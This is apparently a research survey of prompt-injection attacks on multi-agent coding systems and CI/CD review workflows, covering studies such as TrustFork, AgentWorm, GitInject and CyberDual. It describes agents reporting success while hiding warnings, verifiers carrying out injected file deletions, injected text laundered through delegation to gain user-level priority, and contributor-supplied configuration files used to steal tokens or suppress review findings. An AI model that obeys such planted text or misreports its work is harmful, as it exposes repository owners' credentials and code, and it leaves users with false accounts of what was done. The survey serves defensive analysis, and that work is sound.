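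The Gemini models show no such contrast. They never refused the direct request and completed it in about two in five runs. In MetaGPT, where they were almost immune to the web attack, direct requests worked about as well on average as hijacking.

An agent refuses a request based on how that agent sees it, and the refusal doesn't stop the rest of the system, because the orchestrator may treat it as another failed step and look for a way around it. In one AutoGen run, the coder agent refused to write the malicious program. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a comment warning against running it, and the agent that runs code executed it.

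Warnings can also fail to reach the orchestrator. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognized the program as malicious and put warnings in the code, but reported success to the orchestrator. The orchestrator, which had only that report, told it to run the code. In another run, the orchestrator itself decided that executing the file might be unsafe. It tried a harmless dummy file first, noticed that this wasn't what the user had asked for, and then ran the original. Triedman and colleagues describe these as individual incidents and don't say how often they occurred.

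An agent may also be more likely to carry out a request simply because another agent makes it. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models the same malicious command in three ways. Seventeen carried it out when it was in the prompt, 15 when it was in a document they retrieved, and all 18 when another agent asked them to. These are counts of models, not success rates over many trials, and the researchers built the small applications specially for the test. But the result fits the laundering explanation, since only the apparent source of the command had changed.

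### Whose answer does the orchestrator follow?

An orchestrator that consults several agents may notice that one of them is wrong. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how well orchestrators do this. Their benchmark, TrustFork, gives an orchestrator four subagents and a job such as installing a skill or summarising a page. Only the subagents can change the files. The scenarios include poisoned skills, web pages with injected instructions and tampered memory files.

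In every task, Mao and colleagues gave one subagent a risky private goal, which was to ignore danger, pursue the attacker's aim or seek more authority. The other three subagents worked for the user. Because the experiment starts with one agent already compromised, it doesn't measure how often text from an outsider would compromise an agent. The researchers tested eight models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, in up to three agent programs (OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi). Another model judged the 27,826 valid runs.

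When another subagent supplied evidence against the risky subagent's answer, the orchestrator still adopted the risky answer or let it govern the work in 72.0 per cent of runs, averaged over the 16 combinations of model and program (range 48.0 to 100 per cent). When the orchestrator consulted all four subagents and one recommended something dangerous, a safer answer was available in 84.0 per cent of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0 per cent.

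The 72 per cent covers only runs with contradicting evidence, so it is not an attack success rate. That evidence was missing from about half of all tasks even when the orchestrator had to consult every subagent. Following a risky answer also does not always cause damage. In OpenCode, Kimi K3 followed the contradicted answer in 92.0 per cent of cases, yet it had the lowest score for final harm, 12.6 out of 100. GPT-5.6 Sol followed it in 48.6 per cent of cases and scored 20.5. Across all tasks, the risky subagent's answer determined what the system executed about a fifth of the time.

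Mao and colleagues focused on the labels that show an orchestrator which model each subagent runs. When the labels correctly identified the subagents from the orchestrator's own model family, the orchestrator obtained the risky answer in 25.9 per cent of tasks. When the labels were reversed, it did so in 74.6 per cent. An attacker who can alter a label might therefore influence which agent gets the work. The size of the effect is uncertain because, in their paired examples, the models behind the labels change too.

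In a trial with one orchestrator model, MiniMax M3, proving the labels genuine increased the final harm score in all three programs, by 0.2 to 6.5 points. A compromised agent can still have an authentic label. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, but final harm rose slightly in two of the three programs.

Corrections were much more effective before the first action than after it. When all four subagents answered and the orchestrator changed course before the first action, the risk carried through to the end in 13.4 per cent of tasks, compared with 56.5 per cent when it changed course afterwards. Systems rarely repaired the harm from a completed dangerous action, which remained in 96.1 per cent of cases.

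### Two readers of the same page

A subagent assigned to check another's work can be misled by the same injection, as one TrustFork run shows. A user asked for a summary of Python advice from a page that also contained an injected instruction to delete a file. The first subagent fetched the page, deleted the file and returned the summary. The orchestrator then assigned a second subagent to verify the work. The second subagent fetched the same page and confirmed the title, the headings and all nine topics, but it also carried out the injected instruction. The user received a confident summary that didn't mention the missing file.

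At most one of these two subagents could have had the planted goal, so at least one obeyed the page when it was supposed to be working for the user. Both ran the same model, MiniMax M2.5, and both had permission to delete files. The second reading was independent only in that a separate agent did it.

Suppose a hostile page misleads the worker in 20 per cent of runs and the verifier in 20 per cent. If their failures were independent, both would fail in 4 per cent of runs. If they were always misled together, both would fail in 20 per cent, and the verifier would add no protection. Two copies of one model reading the same page are probably closer to the second case, but the TrustFork run is a single example and can't show how close.

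Subagents that read the same page don't always make the same mistake. In another run, all four subagents used GLM-4.7 and read a page with an instruction to change a phone number in the user's contacts. One identified the instruction as an injection. By then the compromised subagent had already changed the number, and the orchestrator didn't check or restore the contacts file. The summary the user had requested was correct, so the task looked complete.

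Comparing the files before and after the work would have exposed both changes without anyone having to trust the page. The verifier needed to read the page to check the summary, but it didn't need permission to delete anything. Evidence from a different model family may also help. In TrustFork, orchestrators still preferred the risky answer in 24.0 per cent of cases when the correction came from a subagent in their own model family, compared with 3.3 per cent when it came from another family. Part of that gap may be because the risky subagent answered first much more often in the same-family cases.

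### Prompts that copy themselves

Early work on attacks between agents focused on text that spreads like a computer virus. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) gave a chain of agents a document with instructions that each agent was meant to follow and repeat to the next. The first agent read the document, and the others had roles such as summariser and editor. For attacks other than data theft, copying the instructions made the attack 13.9 per cent more successful with GPT-4o and 209 per cent more successful with GPT-3.5 when the agents shared their whole message history. In data theft, the extra work of copying interfered with the attack in longer chains.

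Self-copying mattered more when each agent saw only part of the history. Instructions that didn't copy themselves rarely got past the second agent in that setup. Self-copying instructions got further, but were about 20 per cent less successful than with a shared history. This was because a single agent that failed to repeat them stopped them from spreading.

These experiments used old models and simple applications and are now mainly of historical interest. Later work tested software that people use. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw, a general-purpose personal agent that can run commands and chat with other agents. An attack succeeded only if the hostile text got into the victim's configuration file, took effect after a restart and passed to another agent. This happened in 63 per cent of 2,250 trials, ranging from 40 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 84 per cent for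 MiniMax M2.5. The attacking agent had up to three attempts at each victim. On the first attempt alone, the rates ranged from 22 to 62 per cent.

The text spread less far when models had to write it out themselves, because each retelling made it vaguer and less commanding. It reached an average of 3.0 out of five agents in these chains, compared with 4.1 when a web page carried it unchanged and 4.8 when a skill package did. A file also carried the text in the five-step chain of coding agents that Fu and colleagues produced. Shared files therefore let such text spread more easily through a software pipeline than through conversation alone.

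Blocking the harmful command isn't always enough to stop an attack from spreading. Kimi K2.5 executed the attacker's command in 48 per cent of trials but passed the text on in 55 per cent, so some agents spread the attack without running the command. OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the attack completely, but Zhang and colleagues found hardly any public configurations that used the controls needed to stop the spread.

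### Do the results apply to today's coding products?

In coding products, as in the research frameworks, a model often decides which agent does what. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of source code, found that Codex's command-line version lets the model choose when to start a subagent, what task to give it and when to collect the result. OpenCode also lets the model choose, but among specialist agents whose permissions the program enforces. Claude Code lets developers restrict each subagent's tools. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), it also suppresses permission prompts for subagents that work in the background.

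He, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *When Context Gets Root*, which tested how six coding products hand tasks to subagents. Companies train models to give the most weight to system instructions, less to the user's messages and the least to tool results, such as the contents of a file. But when a main agent delegates a task, the surrounding program passes it to the subagent as a user message. If the main agent took the task from a stranger's file, the stranger's words reach the subagent with the priority of a user message rather than a tool result.

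He et al. demonstrated the effect with GPT-5.5 in Codex. A hostile repository contained instructions to start a server that would let outsiders run commands on the machine. When the main agent read the instructions in a file, it inspected the server, recognized the danger and refused. In a second test, the repository's instructions led the main agent to delegate the job, and a subagent running the same model started the server.

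Codex's automatic permission review didn't prevent this. The reviewer is a separate model that decides whether to allow a risky action, partly by looking for signs that the user wanted it. It correctly classified the action as high-risk but allowed it because "the user explicitly approved this exact action". The user hadn't approved it, and the reviewer had mistaken the main agent's message for the user's.

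He and colleagues achieved all 13 of their attack goals in all six products with unrestricted permissions, and under automatic review in the three products that offer it. Once the text had reached the level of a user message, the attacks succeeded 97.3 per cent of the time on average. This average covers only what happens after the main agent has agreed to pass the task on, so it isn't the chance of success from start to finish.

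Newer models may help most at that first step. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 and recent Claude models almost never obeyed the fixed text the researchers planted in ordinary project files, and an agent that ignores a planted request to delegate won't pass it to a subagent. Such resistance matters less against the attack that Triedman and colleagues used, because the first agent only has to report accurately what it read. That attack still requires an orchestrator to mistake content for a status report, and their experiments can't show how often a 2026 model would do so. Architecture matters too. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), injections into a six-agent system succeeded 31.2 per cent of the time before the researchers added defences, well below the means for the 2024 frameworks, though the attacks were also different.

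Some products limit how one agent can direct another. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) describes a mode of Claude Code in which separate sessions report only to the user, so one session's report can't set another's next task. In Claude Code's agent teams, sessions do message one another, but each message is labeled as coming from another session, which should help a reviewer avoid the mistake that Codex's reviewer made. However, the label identifies only the session that sent the message, even if that session is repeating a stranger's text.

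## Do reviewer and tester agents make the pipeline safer?

In one TrustFork run, the subagent sent to verify a summary followed instructions on the same hostile page as the first subagent. The maintainers of the small library also rely on their reviewer and tester agents for a second check. How much these agents help depends on who the attacker is and what the agents read.

Researchers have tested such pipelines against three kinds of attacker. The first is a hostile user who asks the pipeline for harmful software. The second compromises an agent inside the pipeline by altering its instructions or the code and messages it sends. The third is an outsider, like the stranger with the bug report, who controls only text that the agents read.

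Papers often treat attacks by hostile users, compromised agents and outsiders together, but only the outsider's attack is indirect prompt injection. Experiments with hostile users are weak evidence about it, because agents are meant to do what their user asks. Experiments with compromised agents are more useful, since an agent that has obeyed an outsider's text can behave like a compromised one. These experiments measure how far the damage spreads after an injection succeeds, but not how often injections succeed.

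### A tester checks that the code works

*Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development* (Bowers, Khapre and Kalita, 2025) compared three small pipelines: a coder alone, a coder with a tester, and a coder with a reviewer and a tester. The tester wrote its own tests and ran the code against them. The reviewer had to approve the code before the tester received it. Each pipeline attempted the 164 HumanEval exercises three times.

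The experiment modeled a compromised coder agent, whose output the attacker could change. The researchers inserted a function meant to send a password file to an outside address, either once, after the coder's first answer, or after every answer. An attack succeeded if the function was still in the code that the pipeline finally approved or output. The table gives the averages for GPT-4.1-mini, with the number of requests to the model as a measure of cost.

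| Pipeline | Success, inserted once | Success, inserted every time | Model calls without an attack | Model calls under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 100% | 100% | 164 | 164 |
| Coder and tester | 92.48% | 100% | 347 | 350 |
| Coder, reviewer and tester | 1.42% | 6.71% | 529 | 847 to 1,153 |

The tester made little difference because the program still gave the right answers and passed its tests with the inserted function in place. An insertion made only once disappeared if the code failed a test and the coder rewrote it, but this seldom happened with GPT-4.1-mini, which solved about 96 per cent of the exercises.

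Weaker coders accidentally removed the insertion more often. In the pipeline with a tester, Code Llama and Mistral, each with seven billion parameters, solved 24 and 30 per cent of the exercises, and the single insertion survived in 24 and 27 per cent of cases. A better coder makes this attack more likely to succeed because its first draft is more likely to pass the test with the attacker's function still inside. Bowers and colleagues write the opposite, that the code must fail the first test for the attack to succeed, but their figures fit only the explanation given here.

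### What a reviewer adds

With GPT-4.1-mini, the reviewer stopped nearly all the attacks, although its instructions were only to judge whether the code was correct. The reviewer's task was easy because each program was a single short function, and code that uploads a password file doesn't belong in a programming exercise. Bowers and colleagues had expected no attack to succeed and considered the 6.71 per cent success rate high.

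Adding a reviewer did not help much when the model was weak. With Code Llama and Mistral, repeated insertions got past the reviewer about 95 per cent of the time. Single insertions got past it in 20 and 22 per cent of cases, only slightly below the rates with a tester alone.

The number of model calls also rose under attack, from 529 to 847 with one insertion and to 1,153 with repeated insertions, probably because the reviewer kept sending the code back. An attacker who can't get malicious code accepted could still more than double the pipeline's workload.

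The low success rates also depend on what happens to rejected code. The researchers limited review and testing to three rounds each, and counted an attack on the reviewer as successful only if the reviewer approved the code in the last round. But when the testing rounds ran out, the system output the latest version anyway. A real pipeline that did the same after review would release code that its reviewer had rejected three times.

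### Text written for the reviewer

Bowers and colleagues also tried a security agent, which checked the final output of the coder and tester only for security problems. With GPT-4.1-mini, it caught every plain insertion and added just one call per exercise, so it was both more effective and cheaper to run than the general reviewer. It also passed 99.19 per cent of clean programs.

Adding the most effective misleading text alongside the malicious function raised the attack success rate from 0 to 71.95 per cent, although the text did not change what the function did. Mistral had also caught every plain insertion, but 86.59 per cent of attacks succeeded against it with this text. Code Llama did better than either, at 48.37 per cent, and Bowers and colleagues suggest that its poor ability to follow directions may have protected it.

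This part of the study is the most relevant to prompt injection, because the text worked by influencing the agent that read it. The experiment assumed the attacker had access to the coder's output, but an outsider could put similar text in a pull request. A security agent has to read suspicious code closely, so it also reads whatever the attacker has written around it.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found a similar weakness in older systems. In one example, the agents noticed a bug when the code had no comments but missed it when a comment marked it as fixed. The same kind of comment could mislead all six systems in the study.

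*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos et al., 2026) tested whether text written by an outsider could mislead review software that real projects use. The researchers ran Claude Code and CodeRabbit, a specialized review service, in isolated copies of 20 projects. Each of 33 pull requests reversed the fix for a known vulnerability, and its description presented the change as safe. Stock persuasive texts didn't work and sometimes made the reviewer more suspicious. Descriptions that the researchers revised after testing them on a private copy of the reviewer succeeded in 32 of the 33 cases.

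These were adaptive attacks, so the 97 per cent isn't an estimate of the chance that a stranger's first attempt would succeed. The method is still realistic for an open-source project, because outsiders can often copy the code and the review setup. An attacker can then test the attack many times in private, and the project's reviewer may see only the final version.

The descriptions worked mainly through false claims rather than commands. Training a reviewer to ignore every planted instruction would therefore not be enough, because it could still believe the claims.

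When Alexopoulos and colleagues removed the description before review, the reviewer detected the vulnerability again in every affected case. The maintainers could copy this by having the reviewer judge the code before it sees the contributor's explanation. This would lose some information, because a description also helps a reviewer notice when a change does something its author didn't intend. It also wouldn't remove misleading text inside the code itself, where Bowers and colleagues put theirs.

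### Which agent does the attacker control?

*Shadows in the Code*, published in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026, covers both hostile users and compromised agents. The researchers combined 40 ordinary software requests with 12 malicious behaviours, such as recording keystrokes or encrypting files, to make 480 cases. They ran ChatDev, MetaGPT and AgentVerse with GPT-4o-mini and used GPT-4o to judge whether the finished software could carry out the malicious behaviour. On a separate sample of 407 programs, GPT-4o's judgements matched those of human evaluators 86 per cent of the time.

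The attack succeeded in 71 per cent of cases on ChatDev, 84 per cent on MetaGPT and 45 per cent on AgentVerse when the request was harmless and the agents' profiles contained malicious instructions. These are the highest rates from seven combinations of compromised design, coding and testing agents, so they apply to an attacker who picks the most effective combination.

Compromised agents did the most damage late in the process. Compromising only the design agents had almost no effect on ChatDev and was the weakest single-phase attack on MetaGPT. The most dangerous phase to compromise was testing in ChatDev and coding in the other two systems. A malicious coder can write the harmful feature directly, whereas a malicious designer has to get honest coders to build it. ChatDev's testing phase is dangerous because it includes a programmer agent that can change the code, and no later phase checks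 the result.

The maintainers' tester can't edit the code, but it could falsely report that the tests passed. If it could also fix bugs, anyone who hijacked it could change the program after the reviewer had approved it.

In all three systems, compromising some of the agents worked better than compromising all of them. The researchers suggest that agents hesitate when they have to pursue both the user's request and a secret task that conflicts with it. In ChatDev, compromising only the testers worked better than compromising both the testers and the coders. The testers remember the output of earlier phases, so harmful material from the coders may have triggered the testers' safety training. The study didn't test these explanations directly, but the results imply that an attacker can do more by compromising one well-placed agent than by compromising the whole team.

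Agents early in the pipeline can still do great harm if the attacker wants the project to fail. When Huang and colleagues made MetaGPT's product manager faulty, the system scored 22.0 out of 100 on code generation, compared with 26.8 when the engineer was faulty. An error in the requirements can mislead every agent that follows them, while a hidden feature reaches the software only if some agent writes it. The position where a compromised agent does the least harm therefore depends on whether the attacker wants to break the software or add something to it.

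### The user's request and the defensive prompts

In *Shadows in the Code*, the three systems ranked differently when the user was hostile and the agents were honest. The attack succeeded in 93 per cent of cases on ChatDev, 71 per cent on AgentVerse and 45 per cent on MetaGPT. ChatDev and AgentVerse show the user's request to agents throughout the system. MetaGPT shows it only to the first agent, and its other agents receive documents derived from it. The researchers think MetaGPT's lower rate is likely because the malicious part of the request can be lost when the first agent writes the requirements.

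That design offered no protection when the agents themselves were malicious, and MetaGPT then had the highest attack success rate of the three. AgentVerse had the lowest, probably because its agents discuss the work repeatedly, which makes it harder for one agent to control a whole phase.

MetaGPT's arrangement suggests letting only the planner read the original text of the stranger's bug report. But the evidence is indirect, because the 45 per cent figure involves a user, whom the first agent had reason to obey, rather than a stranger. Triedman and colleagues also showed that an agent's report can pass a stranger's request to the next agent even when the report is accurate.

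The researchers also tested defensive prompts that told agents not to access data without permission, copy the program into other files or add harmful code. They put these prompts in the agents' profiles to defend against hostile users, and in the user's request to defend against malicious agents. The rates after defence in this table are the original rates minus the published reductions.

| System | Hostile user | Hostile user, with defence | Malicious agents | Malicious agents, with defence |
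|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | 93% | 20% | 71% | 26% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 5% | 84% | 77% |
| AgentVerse | 71% | 22% | 45% | 3% |

The paper gives these reductions as percentages, but they are almost certainly percentage points. Without the defence, ChatDev avoided producing malicious software in only 1.7 per cent of the hostile-user cases, and the researchers report that the defence increased this share by 72 per cent. A relative increase of 72 per cent would raise it to only 2.9 per cent, which would hardly fit the large fall in successful attacks.

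Defending only the most important agents worked almost as well as defending all of them. When only one phase was defended, the most important agents were the design agents in MetaGPT, the testers in ChatDev and the coders in AgentVerse. In MetaGPT, the design phase includes the only agent that receives the user's request, so that agent sees both the warning and the hostile text.

The defence was much less reliable against malicious agents. In MetaGPT, it removed only 7 of 84 points, perhaps because a warning in the user's request also reaches only the first agent directly. The study did not measure how often the prompts interfere with harmless work. This matters because the list of forbidden actions that Fu and colleagues tried against hostile error messages also blocked many legitimate requests.

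*Shadows in the Code* also compared 13 models as ChatDev's agents under the hostile-user attack. The attack succeeded 42 per cent of the time with Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model of its family in the test, and 88 per cent of the time with Claude 4 Sonnet. A low success rate is not always a sign of good judgement, because a weak model may fail to build the malicious software even if it doesn't object to the request.

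### Does a hierarchy protect the system?

Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to compare linear systems, where each agent passes work to the next, flat systems, where all agents talk to one another, and hierarchical systems, where one agent oversees the others. They made one agent faulty, either by rewriting its profile or by inserting errors into its messages. The faults looked like ordinary mistakes and did not include instructions from an outsider.

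Average performance across four kinds of task fell by 5.5 per cent in the hierarchical systems, 10.5 per cent in the flat systems and 23.7 per cent in the linear ones. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for the hierarchical systems, 12.1 and 9.2 per cent for the two kinds of fault, but still ranks them first. Of the four tasks, code generation had the largest average drop, at 22.6 per cent. A small error can make a whole program fail, while a translation with one poor phrase may still be useful.

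The hierarchical systems did well because the agent at the top saw several versions of an answer and could choose among them. An orchestrator that assigns each task to a single subagent has only one version to work with. TrustFork (Mao et al.) also found that orchestrators don't always choose well when they can compare versions. The study that compared hierarchical systems with other types included only two of each, so it can't separate the effect of the hierarchy from the other differences between the systems.

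In the main experiments on hierarchical systems, the faulty agent was always a subordinate, never the agent that made the final decision. This matters because a false statement can spread further from a coordinator than from a worker. In *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a false statement that started with the coordinating agent reached every agent in both hierarchical frameworks tested. When it started with a worker, the coordinator could contain it, and the average infection rate was 9.7 per cent in LangGraph and 15.9 per cent in CrewAI.

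Naming an agent "reviewer" did not reliably stop the spread either. A wider test planted the statement in the first agent's system instructions, and it reached every agent in five of six frameworks, including some with reviewer or quality-assurance roles. Xie and colleagues then placed false claims in ordinary messages, which is closer to an outsider's attack. On their own, the claims seldom affected the final result, but with credible framing they succeeded at least 76.7 per cent of the time in five frameworks and between 31.7 and 51.7 per cent of the time in CrewAI.

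*ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to judge a system by its structure alone. It tested six systems on 1,356 cases covering three routes of attack: input to an agent, a compromised profile, and altered messages between agents. Systems with a critic, an agent whose role is to find faults, were generally safer. With GPT-4o-mini, attempts to redirect code-generation tasks succeeded in 100 per cent of cases on MetaGPT and 48 per cent on AgentVerse, which has a critic. The published rates combine the routes of attack, so they don't show how much a critic helps against an outsider's text alone.

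CAMEL, another system with a critic, had the lowest rate, 20 per cent. But it solved only 14 per cent of the coding tasks when it wasn't under attack, so it may also have lacked the ability to carry out the attacker's instructions. When CAMEL used GPT-4o, its critic was the most dangerous agent to compromise in attacks meant to redirect the task. Critics are useful because other agents rely on their judgement, but that reliance also makes a compromised critic harmful.

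Extra checks can undo most of the damage caused by a faulty agent. Huang and colleagues told agents to challenge one another's work and added an inspector that read and corrected all the messages. In one linear system, a faulty profile had reduced the coding score from 76.2 to 43.3. The challenges raised it to 70.7, the inspector to 74.4 and both together to 75.0, recovering 96.4 per cent of the loss. However, the agents were correcting mistakes in short exercises, and the faulty agent did not tailor its messages to persuade the inspector.

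### What current reviewers catch in real code

Most of these results come from older or small models working on programs that fit on a page. A reviewer of real software has to find a problem among many files, as Bowers and colleagues acknowledge, but it may also be a far better model than GPT-4.1-mini. *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested three current reviewers on 14 widely used C and C++ libraries. Six attacking models produced 1,088 changes, each containing an exploitable bug. Each reviewer could run and repair the code, and counted as catching an attack if the exploit no longer worked afterwards.

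Claude Code caught 85 per cent of the attacks with Claude Sonnet 5 and 88 per cent with Claude Opus 4.8. Codex with GPT-6-Sol caught 91 per cent. These rates are high for subtle bugs in real software, and they are better evidence about current reviewers than the HumanEval results.

The threat here is a malicious contributor or a compromised coder, not an injection that takes control of the reviewer. The attackers wrote the comments and commit messages that the reviewers read, but they couldn't test their attacks on the reviewers beforehand. This may partly explain why these reviewers did so much better than those Alexopoulos and colleagues tested, which also ran older models. The reviewers' instructions specifically asked for exploitable memory errors, and Yang and colleagues did not measure how many harmless changes the reviewers would reject.

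Passing the project's own tests was again poor evidence of safety. All three reviewers ran those tests more often when they missed an attack than when they caught one, and the tests passed in most of the misses. Reviewers did better when they wrote new test inputs. Sonnet 5 wrote none in 60 per cent of its misses, compared with 27 per cent of its catches. The difference may not be entirely due to the new tests, since reviewers are more likely to test code that already looks suspicious.

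When a Claude reviewer missed an attack, it usually approved the change. GPT-6-Sol rejected the change in 79 per cent of its misses but then repaired the wrong code, so the exploit still worked. If the pipeline had discarded rejected changes instead of shipping the reviewer's repairs, only about 2 per cent of the attacks would have got past GPT-6-Sol, but the maintainers would also have lost any good changes it rejected by mistake.

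### Is a second reviewer worth having?

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human inspection of code, but it treats prompt injection against the reviewer as a major threat. It recommends that several independent reviewers, possibly with different models and instructions, agree before a change is accepted. Unlike a human reviewer, who will usually admit to being unsure, a model may approve a change without any sign of doubt.

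However, different models' errors are not fully independent. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors. The questions were largely multiple-choice, so the figure can't be applied directly to code review.

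*CyberDual* has more relevant figures. About 14.3 per cent of the attacks survived review by Sonnet 5, and 9.2 per cent survived GPT-6-Sol. If their mistakes were independent, about 1.3 per cent would survive both:

0.143 × 0.092 ≈ 0.013

In fact, GPT-6-Sol caught 69 per cent of the attacks that Sonnet 5 missed, which leaves about 4.4 per cent:

0.143 × 0.31 ≈ 0.044

Adding a reviewer from a second vendor helped a great deal, but about three times as many attacks got past both reviewers as would be expected if their mistakes were independent. Only 28 of the 1,088 attacks got past all three reviewers. Adding a second reviewer from the same company also helped sometimes. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 missed mostly the same attacks in one part of the benchmark and mostly different ones in another.

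For the stranger's pull request, the maintainers would also need to have at least one reviewer model judge the code without seeing the description, because a false description can mislead two models even if they come from different companies.

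## What has been shown in real repositories and build systems?

Some projects let a stranger's pull request start a reviewer agent before any maintainer has looked at the request. The agent runs inside the project's CI/CD system, whose rules control which files it loads, which credentials it can reach and what happens to its output. Most of the experiments on reviewer and tester agents left out the CI/CD system. Tests on live build systems and a series of public disclosures since August 2025 show that the system's rules often determine whether an attack works.

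### How an agent runs inside CI/CD

GitHub projects store their automated jobs, called workflows, as files in the repository. Each file lists the events that start the workflow, such as a new issue, comment or pull request. When one occurs, a computer called a runner carries out the steps in the file.

When an AI agent reviews a pull request, the workflow may copy the request's title and description into the agent's prompt. A checkout step downloads the code with the change merged, so the contributor's files reach the runner before any maintainer has accepted them. The runner also has credentials, usually a GitHub token for acting on the repository and a key for the model provider's service. When the agent finishes, it may post a comment, approve the change or write files, and this output may trigger other workflows or be loaded by them.

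To protect projects from hostile contributions, GitHub withholds their stored secrets from jobs started by a fork, the separate copy of a project on which an outsider normally works. This protection applies under the ordinary pull-request trigger, but a project can choose another trigger that makes the secrets available. The safeguard stops an outsider's code from running with the project's privileges, but the agent is the project's own program, so an outsider can misuse those privileges by getting the agent to follow their instructions.

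Most of these set-ups have one agent in a chain of ordinary programs, so they are not strictly multi-agent pipelines. The handovers carry a similar risk, because a release program that loads files from an earlier job cannot determine whether they are safe. Among the public cases below, only a flaw in a Codex workflow involved one agent run misleading another.

### Eleven attacks on live workflows

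*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested such attacks on GitHub itself. For each run, its software created a new repository, installed a workflow, submitted a malicious contribution and then deleted the repository. Where a successful attack would leave a trace, such as a token in a public comment, a program checked for it through GitHub's interface, so a hijacked agent couldn't influence the verdict. Where the aim was a misleading review, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the outcome, and the researchers checked every verdict they reported.

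The study covered eleven attacks and five workflows built on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent. Not every attack suited every workflow, so the researchers tried 23 combinations of attack goal and workflow, and 15 succeeded with at least one model. They ran each combination five times per model, and on GitHub the five runs always gave the same result.

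Every provider was vulnerable to at least one attack that the researchers rated high severity, though not with every model. The serious attack on Cline's agent made it list the owner's private repositories in reply to an issue. The agent was running GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted every attempt to steal credentials or distort a review, but older models from the same companies did not.

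All four providers' agents were also vulnerable to an attack that runs up the owner's costs. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit an extremely long pull request that made the agent read and write as much as possible. With Opus 4.7, the attack cost the owner $1.11 when the model complied and $0.32 when it refused. These sums are small, but the owner pays even when the model refuses, because it has to read the request first.

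### Why a stranger's file carries the owner's authority

A project's owner needs a reliable way to tell a coding agent how the project works, so Anthropic's GitHub workflow, for example, instructs the model to follow the file CLAUDE.md. Before the review starts, the agent's software looks for this file in the checked-out folder without verifying who wrote it.

If a pull request adds or changes a configuration file, the checkout step delivers the contributor's version, and the reviewing agent receives that text as if it were the repository owner's instructions. AIShellJack tested rule files that a developer had already adopted, whereas in GitInject the instructions arrive with the unmerged change that the agent is supposed to judge.

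Isbarov and colleagues compared this route with ordinary text in a pull request or issue. The table counts attacks, each tested five times, and leaves out the attack on the owner's budget.

| Model | Attacks that worked through a pull request or issue | Attacks that worked through a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
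| GPT-4o-mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

In one pair of tests, the researchers told Gemini to reveal the key for Google's model service. With all three Gemini models, the instruction failed in every run when it was in the pull request's description and succeeded in every run when it was in GEMINI.md. The wording was the same, so the difference came from the authority the software gave GEMINI.md.

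Another attack affected only Claude's judgement as a reviewer. The pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw, along with a configuration file that excluded that kind of code from review. Claude followed the restriction and reported only unrelated issues, although it had found the flaw when the file was absent. The attack used no suspicious command that a sandbox could block, and its only sign was the missing review comment about the flaw.

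The results held when the attacks were reworded. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote two attacks ten times each, and the researchers tested the new versions on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 worked when placed in the configuration file and failed when placed in the pull request's description.

The same two attacks also worked from a configuration file in all five runs on GitLab and on Hugging Face, two other sites that host code. The researchers wrote the workflows for these tests themselves. On Hugging Face, token theft also worked from the pull request's description, but it never did on the other two sites. Isbarov and colleagues suspect that the Hugging Face agent treats the description and the configuration file alike, but they didn't examine it closely enough to confirm this.

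Five identical results leave considerable uncertainty about the true success rate. The researchers calculate that no successes in five runs is consistent with a true rate as high as 43.4 per cent, and five successes with a rate as low as 56.6 per cent. The table therefore shows a clear difference between the two routes but can't establish that any model is immune.

The results apply to projects that have given an agent the access it needs to review strangers' work automatically, and many projects with an AI workflow may not have done so. For Gemini, the researchers replaced the ordinary trigger with the one that makes secrets available to forks, an option that Google documents with a security warning. The Claude and Codex workflows on GitHub kept the ordinary trigger, and the paper doesn't explain how those jobs obtained a model key when the request came from a fork.

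### What simulators miss

Researchers usually test agents in simulators, which return invented results for the agent's actions. Isbarov and colleagues checked how well three simulators, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, predict what happens on GitHub. They compared 69 channels, each a combination of attack, model and assigned job. In live execution, 14 channels succeeded and 55 failed.

AgentDojo missed 10 of the 14 attacks that succeeded on GitHub and wrongly predicted success for 8 of the 55 that failed. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted that every attack would fail, so they missed all 14 successes and raised no false alarms. Their predictions matched the GitHub results 79.7 per cent of the time, compared with 73.9 per cent for AgentDojo. Overall agreement is a poor measure when most attacks fail, because a simulator that always predicted failure would also score 79.7 per cent here.

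Most of the misses occurred because the simulated runner lacked a file that exists on a real one. GitHub's standard checkout step saves the token in that file, where a hijacked agent can find it. In the simulation, an agent that obeyed the attacker found no token, so the simulator recorded a failed attack. The false alarms arose because the simulator lacked the real sandbox and limits on network traffic.

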